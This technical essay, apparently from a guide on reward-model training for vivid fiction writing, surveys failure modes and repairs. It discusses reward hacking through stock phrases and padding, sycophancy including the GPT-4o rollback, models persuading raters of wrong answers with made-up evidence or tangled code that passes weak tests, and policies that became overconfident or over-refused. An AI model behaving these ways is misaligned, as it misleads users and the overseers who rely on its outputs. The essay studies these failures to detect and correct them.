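A stock phrase is useful to a policy because it fits almost anywhere. A mention of a character's wide eyes can follow nearly any tense excerpt, and neither the raters nor the reward model can detect how often the phrase recurs.

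The KL penalty gives little protection if the base model already uses the phrase. Raising a phrase's frequency from q to p costs as little as

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Going from 2% of continuations to 50% therefore costs 1.27 nats, about a fifth of the 6 nats allowed in 2019.

The clearest measured case of a model exploiting a surface feature is the story policy of Raychev and colleagues, which began nearly all its stories with the same line. For descriptiveness, the only evidence is the nine published continuations from 2019, which repeatedly mention someone's nose, eyes or fingers, though more in a similar grammatical construction than in a fixed phrase.

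Training on AI labels may also teach the policy to use stock phrases. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward learned from an AI judge inherits that judge's linguistic biases. If the judge favors phrases that language models overuse, the policy will learn to use them too.

A developer can find phrases the policy overuses, which the reward curve won't reveal, by comparing its text with the base model's. The developer samples 1,000 continuations of different excerpts from each model, counts every sequence of three to five words, and sorts the sequences by how much more often the policy uses them. A sequence that appears twice in the base model's text and 60 times in the policy's is worth checking. If the developer replaces it with a plainer equivalent and scores the text again, the change in score shows how much the reward model favors the wording.

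### Piled-up adjectives and sensory detail

Excess detail is harder to treat as an error because the training is meant to increase detail. Under the 2019 instructions, quantity counted as well as vividness, and the ordinary GPT-2 sentences used to train a reward model include few with too much detail. Penalizing every adjective would lower the scores of good and bad descriptions alike.

The nearest measured evidence comes from training on rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, used GRPO with lists of criteria that a language model checked. Criteria that required something to be present made up 90.2% of the weight, and for a given prompt longer answers met more of them. Judges who didn't use the rubric rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for accuracy, concision, relevance and overall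 quality. This was a single training run and did not concern fiction. But a descriptiveness rubric that gives points for a sight, a sound and a smell also consists almost entirely of criteria that require something to be present, so it would probably encourage padding too.

The policy in that study also got better at appearing to meet the criteria. Of the criteria that the training judge newly counted as met, stronger judges rejected 39% at first and 65% later. The equivalent in fiction would be a story that mentions a smell in passing and gets credit for sensory writing.

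An independent audit, also cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tested the Skywork reward model that they and the GR3 researchers used. The audit edited texts without changing their length, and the reward model favoured 10 of 17 features that a strong language model rated unfavourably, including invented supporting details. Inventing details is acceptable in fiction, but a reward model that favours any added detail could also favour details that contradict the excerpt.

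When a model exploits a descriptiveness reward by piling on detail, its samples have more adjectives per 100 words, or more details per sentence, while length stays level. Researchers can find where the excess begins by starting with "The inn smelled of wet wool" and adding smoke, then old beer, then horse sweat, then candle fat. They score every version with the reward model and have raters compare each with the one before. If raters stop preferring the addition at the third smell but the score keeps rising, the reward model has not learned when to stop rewarding more detail.

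### Loss of variety between samples

The reward model scores one text at a time, so only the entropy part of the KL penalty discourages the policy from writing the same continuation twice. Continuations can become alike, both for a single excerpt and across different excerpts.

Sameness within an excerpt usually shows up in the logs as falling entropy. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends checking it alongside reward spread and length. That advice comes from training on rewards a program can check, but there is reason to expect the same pattern with GRPO and a learned reward. As the samples in a group become more alike, their scores move closer together, and GRPO amplifies the noise in close scores.

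Entropy can stay fairly high even when excerpts resemble each other. For example, a policy could put a gesture in every sentence while varying all the other words. The measures of word variety and sentence patterns described earlier would detect this. In the story experiment, anyone who read twenty of the stories together would have noticed the shared opening line.

Raising β brings back some variety but also weakens the push toward vividness. It doesn't teach the reward model that repetition is a fault.

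### Four repairs

Ordinary **length penalties** have had mixed results, even apart from the failures that led to GR3. Park and colleagues (2024) added one to direct preference optimization. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in one setting, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the dataset's own about 56% of the time without the penalty and 45% with it. They estimate that chance doesn't explain the drop, although the original paper did not consider it significant.

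**Matched training pairs** address the problem earlier, in the comparisons. One approach is to balance the data so that longer texts don't win more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues (2024) did this on a dataset of answers to questions, and the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. But the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. Bu and colleagues (2025) lost only 3.2 points of accuracy with the same method and dataset, but GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy in 25% of cases and the ordinary policy in 45%. Balancing apparently removed useful information along with the bias.

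Constructing new pairs looks more promising. Liu and colleagues (2025) mixed in answers to other prompts so that the reward model would stop rewarding features that score well whatever the prompt. The policy's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 33.46 to 52.49, and its answers became shorter. However, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%, and these results come from a single model family and have no margins of error.

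Automatically generated comparisons would suit descriptiveness well. A plain continuation that follows from an excerpt should beat a vivid one taken from a different excerpt, and a program can produce thousands of such pairs without a rater. Training on them would teach the reward model to penalize stock phrases and characters from other scenes. Raters would still need to compare continuations with equal numbers of words and adjectives, so that the model learns what else makes a sentence vivid.

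Using **several reward models together** helps when their errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) selected answers with a group of reward models, and an AI judge rated the results above those selected with one. But when all the models shared a bias, such as scoring longer summaries higher, using a group did not remove it. Five descriptiveness models trained on the same 5,000 comparisons would probably all give higher scores to texts that mention wide eyes. Averaging their scores would reduce random errors but not a bias in the comparisons. The texts the models score most differently are also good ones to send to raters.

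**Fresh comparisons** of text from the current policy train the reward model on the kind of text it now has to score. In the 2019 experiments, they helped with summaries but made almost no difference to descriptiveness. If all four continuations in a comparison mention eyes, the rater's choice gives no information about whether eyes are overused, so each comparison should include a text without the quirk. This text can come from the base model or an earlier policy, or it can be an edited copy.

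Raters also need to see more continuations at once to catch repetition. They could compare two pages, each showing one policy's continuations of ten different excerpts, and choose the page they would rather go on reading. A reward model for single texts can't learn directly from that choice, but the developer would learn from it that the ordinary comparisons are missing something.

### A penalty that moved the problem

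A repair can remove one quirk and strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They produced a case of it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with GRPO on the scores of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens to each prompt from UltraFeedback, a collection of requests to assistants, and training ran for 600 steps. The researchers subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens and tried λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

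They then tested the model's knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
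| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

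The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended and left the MMLU score unchanged. On TriviaQA, however, the model was right less often and slightly more confident. A separate test found no clear change in whether the model abandoned its answers when the user pushed back.

The proposed explanation is that a length penalty encourages the policy to drop qualifications because they take up words. Earlier research also found that reward models give higher scores to confident answers. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test whether those higher scores caused the change. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15, while confidence rose by 0.04.

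The strength of the penalty also matters. Without a penalty, answers had grown by only 12 tokens, probably in part because of the 256-token limit. At λ = 4, their length was nearly back to where it started, and the drop in accuracy was within the margin of error. The penalty did clear harm at λ = 8, where it made answers shorter than they had been before training. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 was 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs varied considerably. The researchers used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the TriviaQA answers.

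Other experiments suggest that the new quirk is hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, but this time the policies had become overcautious and refused too many requests.

### Why a fixed dataset cannot tell a cure from a shift

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of texts, checking that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it is still accurate. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a repair that removes the model's reliance on surface features from one that shifts it to other features, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text.

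Their argument is easy to adapt to descriptiveness. Suppose the reward adds up three features of a continuation, namely length, mentions of the body and true vividness, and only vividness matters. Each feature follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We repair the reward by removing length from the sum. Under a KL penalty, this changes the best policy's average for each of the other features by

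change = −(correlation of that feature with length in the base model's text) / β

The table shows four base models, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with body | Correlation of length with vividness | Change in body | Change in vividness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Cure |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a new quirk |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful shift |
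| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Now test the repaired reward on a fixed set of texts in which the three features are unrelated. The texts, the rewards and the true quality are the same in every row, so any test result must be the same too. What differs is how the base model writes. When it writes at length it also tends to write more or less about bodies, and removing the reward for length changes how much of that the policy produces. (The paper's own example uses a positive correlation with the second feature, which therefore falls. Its definition counts a change in either direction as a shift.)

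The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the test texts have a different distribution from the base model's own texts. If the test texts come from the base model, as they did in the 2019 comparisons, a developer can estimate what the policy will do by giving high-scoring samples more weight, but only while the policy stays close to the base model.

Lamparth and colleagues found this problem in practice when they applied a correction by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) to five real reward models. The correction fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the reward. Across all answers, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But choosing the best of 64 answers means comparing answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from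 0.103 to 0.116. For one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers to mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. For the other four, it changed by less than a percentage point.

The remedy is to train one policy on the original reward and another on the repaired one, then compare the text they produce for true quality and use of other features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to tell the four outcomes apart, though only for the tracked features.

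### Thirty published repairs

None of the 30 repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all of this evidence. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of those the evidence comes from new tests that Lamparth and colleagues ran. One of the two, a method that Fein and Lamparth had helped develop, worsened results for one of five reward models. Another twelve improved the policy in the reported tests, but those tests did not measure enough other features to rule out a shift. For the remaining thirteen, the published results did not isolate the repair's effect on the policy's quality.

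Measuring quality and a stated list of other features on the policy's own text is a demanding standard, and some of the twelve repairs are probably cures even if they don't meet it. GR3 is not one of the twelve, but the chat results described above consist of benchmark scores and token counts, so they leave the same question open. GR3 used the same reward model as the run that became overconfident, so confidence is an obvious thing to check.

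### Checking a repair to a descriptiveness model

For chat assistants, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). Confidence and sycophancy hardly apply to a continuation of a novel. The 2019 samples and the quirks above suggest a different list:

| Feature | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Average tokens, and the share of texts that use the full allowance |
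| Density | Adjectives and physical details per 100 words |
| Senses | Share of texts with a sound, a smell or a touch |
| Subject | Share that describe a body, and share that describe a place |
| Dialogue | Share that contain speech |
| Fit | Share that bring in a person or place foreign to the excerpt |
| Stock phrases | Word sequences the policy uses far more than the base model |
| Variety | Similarity among 20 continuations of the same excerpt |

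The samples should come from both policies, one trained on the original reward and the other on the repaired reward, with the same base model, the same β and several seeds for each. Picking the best of 64 samples with each reward model takes less compute and can serve as a first test. Lamparth and colleagues also advise repeating the comparison with a base model from a different family, since they prove that the same repair can succeed with one base model and fail with another.

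New raters should judge quality again. With 400 continuations from each policy, the margin of error on a difference between two shares of about 30% is 6.5 percentage points. If a developer tracks ten unrelated features, the chance that at least one crosses that margin by luck is about 40%, so the developer should check any surprising shift on new samples.

The developer also has to normalise the repaired scores again before comparing policies, because removing a feature's credit can change their spread. If the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.8, training at β = 0.15 has the same effect as training at about 0.19 did before the repair, and this change won't show up in accuracy on pairs.

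Suppose the repair removes credit for adjectives, and they fall from 9 to 5 per 100 words. If raters like the new text no better and the share of continuations that describe bodies has risen from 40% to 70%, the policy has replaced one exploited feature with another. If nothing else has changed but raters prefer the old text, the adjectives were probably improving it, and the next step would be to remove only a quarter or half of the credit. If one of these weaker repairs beats the original reward, the full repair removed too much credit. If none does, the credit for adjectives contained real information about vividness, and the reward model needs better comparisons instead of a correction.

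## Qualities that raters misjudge

A learned reward can be wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict the raters, for example by giving extra credit for a fourth smell that no rater wants. Or it may predict them well while the raters themselves are wrong about the quality. Let q be a text's true quality, h the raters' average judgment and r the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Then

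r = q + (h − q) + (r − h)

Most of the repairs described so far reduce r − h. Fresh comparisons, for instance, train the reward model on raters' judgments of the policy's latest text. They don't reduce h − q, and they can make the reward model reproduce the raters' mistake more closely.

For descriptiveness, h − q is probably small, because a rater can judge vividness by reading the excerpt and the continuation. Raters often can't judge accuracy or honesty from the text alone. For example, the sentence "The plane took off on March 9" reads the same whether or not it is true.

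A developer can tell the two errors apart by showing raters the texts that the reward model scores highest. If the raters reject them, the reward model has mispredicted the raters' judgments. If the raters approve of them but people with more time and the source material do not, the raters have misjudged the texts.

### The summariser that copied

The second kind of error appeared in 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues applied their method to summarizing Reddit posts and news articles. Their policies read up to 500 tokens of a post or article and wrote up to 75. After training on 60,000 comparisons, they mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news, although nothing in the network's design encouraged copying.

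The table compares this policy with other sources of summaries. In each pair of figures, the first is for Reddit and the second for news.

| Source of the summary | Sentences not in the original | Accurate, out of 30 | Raters preferred the copying policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying policy | 29%, 2.5% | 26, 29 | – |
| Base model | 96%, 92% | 6, 6 | 96%, 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | 97%, 84% | 8, 19 | 97%, 80% |
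| The same model, then trained on raters' choices | 94%, 70% | 11, 20 | 80%, 74% |
| People | 99%, 97% | not counted | 96%, 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | none | not counted | 45%, 40% |

Raters preferred the copying policy's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. OpenAI said in the announcement that the researchers disagreed, finding the human summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. They published no count to support this, so it is only an informed opinion.

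One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told raters to mark down information that did not appear in the source, but did not mention copying. (According to the paper, raters also had to penalise redundancy, but the printed instructions don't include this.) The base model sometimes copied, its copies were accurate, and training reinforced the habit. The accuracy counts fit this explanation, since models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. If this explanation is right, the raters made no mistake, because they followed their instructions and the researchers had not asked for a summary in new words.

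Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also judged the human summaries accurate, and those still lost. The second explanation is speed, since a rater can confirm in seconds that a sentence appears in the article but has to understand both texts to check a paraphrase. OpenAI described the resulting shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." Raters also preferred the first three sentences of the source to human summaries for 97% of posts and 89% of articles, which is consistent with this shortcut. But the paper has no record of how long raters took or how they chose, so the shortcut is an inference. A careful rater who applied the rule about missing information very strictly might also have preferred a copy.

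Agreement rates also suggest that raters judged summaries by a different standard from the researchers, even on text from the base model, before any policy had learned to copy. If both groups had favoured the same summary of each post and the raters were merely less consistent, a researcher and a rater should have agreed 52% of the time, assuming as before that the remaining votes split evenly. They agreed 38% of the time, give or take 5 points. For sentiment, the same calculation gives 47%, close to the measured 44%. However, the paper's main text gives 46% rather than 38% for summaries, which would make this evidence much weaker.

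The policy did vary what it copied. It reproduced the first three words of a news article 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". The base model skipped those openings too, so the difference is not evidence that the reward model had learned which sentences matter.

### Why more comparisons do not help

More comparisons bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgment, even when that judgment is wrong. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A hundred comparisons would measure this preference to within about 10 points, and 10,000 would measure it to within 1 point. The extra data would only make the reward model favor the wrong answer more reliably. A larger reward model would also learn the raters' preference more accurately. In the summary task, raters liked the first three sentences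 of the source even more than the copying policy's output, so predicting their choices better would have encouraged still more copying.

Training then magnifies the error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for answers that agree with a user's false belief. If the base model agrees with probability p, the best policy under a KL penalty changes that probability by

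change = p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z

Here A is the average of exp(r/β) over answers that agree, C is the same average over answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average score.

Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing answers then average 0.1. If the base model agrees half the time, training at β = 1 lowers agreement to 44%. At β = 0.5 it rises to 58%, and at β = 0.15 it exceeds 99%. A developer who tested this reward with light optimization (β = 1) would see agreement fall and might conclude that the reward was safe.

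Shapira and colleagues add that the effect nearly vanishes when the base model almost never agrees, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This holds under weak optimization but not always under strong optimization. In the example, a base model that agrees 1% of the time would agree about 92% of the time after training at β = 0.15.

In their analysis, whether the learned reward favours agreement depends on a particular bias in the raters' preferences, which a larger sample does not change. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers, just large enough to stop agreement from rising above the base model's level. This requires a way to recognise what the user believes and that the belief is false. It also does not remove any agreement the base model already had.

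### Agreement with users

Agreeing with a user's false belief is one form of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the studies that established sycophancy in language models. Perez and colleagues (2022) showed that dialogue models echo the views users state. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy across commercial assistants, and found that people and preference models often prefer a sycophantic response if it is well written.

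In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem simply to too much weight on short-term feedback.

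The checks before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release and went with the users' verdict. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release.

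OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements, so it is unclear from this account how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. The situation it describes is harder than the 2019 style task because ChatGPT users are often rating responses to their own ideas or decisions, while a person who rates a continuation about Ailia has no stake in it.

Newer measurements suggest that raters prefer agreement less strongly than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined 41,783 graded instances from three human preference datasets. An AI grader scored how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader had matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed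 more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is appropriate, because agreeing with a valid claim is usually right. But a reward model may learn the broader rule that agreement is good. The last column differs sharply between collections. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable response, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. That seems likely,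 but the collections also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the raters or their task.

Yang and colleagues question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, the instruction-tuned models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine pairings of model family and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a later training stage that used rewards a program can check.

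These models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so the result doesn't rule out OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. But it does mean that better raters alone probably wouldn't remove sycophancy. Preference data can also pass on sycophancy that no rater chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that even when the data are neutral, which model writes the responses can affect whether sycophantic agreement spreads. The paper tests for sycophantic agreement by checking whether a model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objects.

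### Persuasive wrong answers

A model can also mislead raters who have no opinion for it to flatter. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

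| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The trained question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' few simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

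Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code, repeated part of the experiment and found serious faults in the set-up (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The reward model for the passage questions was never given the passage, so it could reward only how an argument sounded. The policy received a passage cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. It could therefore learn to be persuasive while hardly being able to learn to be right.

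They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and a higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they kept the other changes but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the full passage, while the newer model or the reasoning probably explains at least part of why the reward hacking disappeared.

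The replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. Those tests are still evidence that readers with limited time can approve persuasive errors even when they are paid to be right, but they are poor evidence for the more important claim that ordinary training produces such errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how strong that incentive is when paid raters supply the comparisons and the models have the information they need.

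### Helping raters judge

**Better pay and training.** No experiment described above varied pay or training while holding everything else constant. Bonuses did not keep the evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues from misjudging answers, but lack of time may have limited them more than pay did. They had three minutes, which is too short to read the passages carefully, since these averaged 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The official answers to the same questions came from three to five people with no time limit. So people could judge these answers well, but not under raters' usual working conditions.

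The best sign that experience helps is that OpenAI's expert testers noticed something ordinary users did not. But this is only one case, which the company described afterward, and the testers did not identify the problem clearly enough to stop the release. For a project that depends on accuracy, it seems sensible to give experts ample time to judge some of the comparisons and check how often ordinary raters agree with them.

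Ziegler and colleagues suggested that raters describe a summary's problems instead of choosing the best summary, but they did not test this. A rater could mark each statement that the source does not support, each sentence copied whole and each important point left out. Finding omissions is the hardest of these tasks because it requires a good understanding of the article. A rater could no longer complete all three by relying on a shortcut such as preferring copied text.

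Indirect evidence suggests that raters respond to specific requests. The 2019 instructions specified accuracy, and the number of accurate summaries from the policy rose from 6 to 26 out of 30 on Reddit posts and from 6 to 29 on news. The danger is that the policy learns to satisfy only the literal request. If whole copied sentences were banned, for example, it might copy sentences and change one word.

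**AI help.** Language models can help a rater by pointing out possible errors, writing tests for a program, breaking a task into smaller ones or arguing opposing sides. Wen and colleagues list these methods but note that most studies do not test them on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here. They tested a different tool, a probe meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on their models, although a similar probe had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly.

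Results are more encouraging for the narrower task of spotting sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a language model that coded conversations agreed with human raters 79.0% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 72.9% of the time. The paper shows that these rates are expected if the model is right about 93% of the time and each person about 84%. But that calculation assumes independent errors. If the raters all made the same mistake and the model had learned it from people, they would agree often despite being wrong.

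AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to make AI judges reward agreement. After training, the model scored 2.95 points higher on inappropriate agreement than one trained on rubrics that played down those values. Randomly chosen values raised inappropriate agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, so the problem lies in particular criteria rather than in rubrics generally.

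**Checks against sources.** The strongest result comes from the replication by Chandna and colleagues, where a reward model's accuracy was near chance without the full passage and 72% with it, although the result doesn't cover human raters. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models improved and misled people far less often when they were wrong. A developer with trusted answers or a reliable source should therefore use them in the reward and make sure that both the raters and the reward model can see them. Many questions have neither, such as whether an assistant should have encouraged someone to quit a job.

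### From style to honesty

There is a good argument that success with style is weak evidence of success with honesty. Raters can see all the evidence for vividness in the text, so no argument can persuade them that a flat sentence is vivid. They may lack the evidence to judge honesty, and training then favours the errors they miss, because the errors they notice receive low scores. On this view, the 86% win rate for descriptiveness shows that a language model can learn what raters reward, but training for honesty also requires raters to reward the right thing.

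The two 2019 tasks illustrate this argument but don't prove it, because they also differed in other ways. The summary policies trained on twelve times as many comparisons as the style policy, wrote longer texts, and used comparisons collected during training, when checks on raters were weakest. Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality. The style result might also include undetected errors, since the same pool of raters trained and judged the policy.

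The opposing view is that raters fail mainly because developers ask vague questions and give them too little time. The rise in accurate summaries supports this, as do the reliable answers from readers without a time limit. The differences between preference datasets are weaker support, because the datasets also differ in many other ways. Careful questions probably reduce raters' errors a good deal when raters can check the answer against material they already have. There is no comparable evidence that rewording the question helps when checking takes hours or nobody knows the answer.

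The summary task would be a good test of this. Two groups of raters could judge the same summaries, one choosing the best and the other marking unsupported statements, copied sentences and missing points. Researchers would train a policy on each set of judgments, and readers with the full articles and no time limit would compare the results. If these readers clearly preferred the second policy's summaries, the 2019 failure would be due more to the question raters were asked than to any limit on what they can judge.

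## When prompting, examples or another method is the better choice

GPT-2 could not follow an instruction to write vividly because it treated all input as text to continue. The sentence "Describe this scene vividly" would have become part of the story. Current models follow such instructions, and some write vividly without one. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and de Oliveira (2026) had Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, write a scene about two people breaking up over dinner. Before they altered the model, it wrote of "flickering candlelight" and "long, dancing shadows on the crisp white tablecloth".

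A new policy therefore has to outperform a good prompt, which takes almost no effort to write. The likely faults in a model's writing have also changed. Candlelight and dancing shadows count as vivid under the 2019 instructions, but they are also clichés, so a team today may need to improve the quality of the description rather than increase the amount.

### A written instruction

A prompt leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the text it responds to. Unlike a scoring formula, the prompt doesn't have to define vividness, because the model has already learned from its training text how people use the word. The 2019 instructions to raters are a good starting point, with additions for what they left out:

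*Continue the passage in one or two sentences. Describe what someone there could see, hear, smell or touch. Choose one or two precise details that belong to this scene, and add no new people or places.*

Longer instructions can dilute any single request. *Tournament of Prompts* (2025), which improves prompts by having them compete, includes an optimized instruction for writing tasks. "Vivid sensory details" is one of its 25 requests, which also include strong hooks, natural dialogue and memorable closing statements. Most of them are irrelevant to a two-sentence continuation.

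A prompt can also include sample passages. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested style imitation with up to 20 excerpts per author and got the best results with five. But examples don't always help, so a team should test its instruction with and without them.

### Training on chosen examples

Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's ordinary training on texts that have the desired quality, which raises the probability of each token in them. It needs good passages but no bad ones or raters. Many teams train only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which they can later remove.

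The best evidence that fine-tuning can improve literary writing comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 authors. Each training example paired a description of an excerpt's content with the excerpt itself. Trained readers had an estimated 74% chance of preferring the AI text to a human imitation on style, and 58% on quality. An AI detector flagged 97% of the texts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, which fits the finding that fine-tuning removed many clichés.

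Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Results were no better for authors with more text to train on. The study compared fine-tuned text and prompted text separately with human writing, so it measures the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting only indirectly. By that measure, fine-tuning improved quality for 24 of the 30 authors.

For descriptiveness, the team would select passages by how descriptive they are rather than by author. The model would also learn whatever else those passages share. If most come from nineteenth-century novels, it may write longer sentences and mention carriages more often.

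### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons as a reward model but trains the language model on them directly. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π\* = ρ · exp(r/β) / Z, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β · log Z

Raters compare continuations of the same excerpt, so the unknown β · log Z is the same for both and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains depends only on probabilities that the two language models can supply. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss, where y_w is the chosen text, y_l the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)):

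loss = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ) ) ]

The policy's own log ratio therefore replaces the reward model's score. Training needs no separate reward model, value function or new samples. The same cancellation works for a choice among four texts, so this method would also fit the 2019 comparisons.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has tripled the probability of the chosen continuation and halved that of the rejected one. The odds between them have changed by a factor of 6, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × log 6), or 0.61, which corresponds to a predicted preference of only 54%. To predict a 78% preference, the policy would have to change the odds by a factor of about 300,000. A small β therefore allows the policy to move very far from the base model.

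Developers can also construct the pairs without raters. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on examples, then uses DPO to strengthen a character's style. To produce the rejected texts, it removes the character's typical vocabulary from the prompt, so the model expresses the same meaning in blander words. It discards pairs in which one text is much longer than the other. A team could also pair continuations written with and without the instruction to be vivid, but this would mostly build the prompt's effect into the weights. The model would not learn which vivid continuations people prefer.

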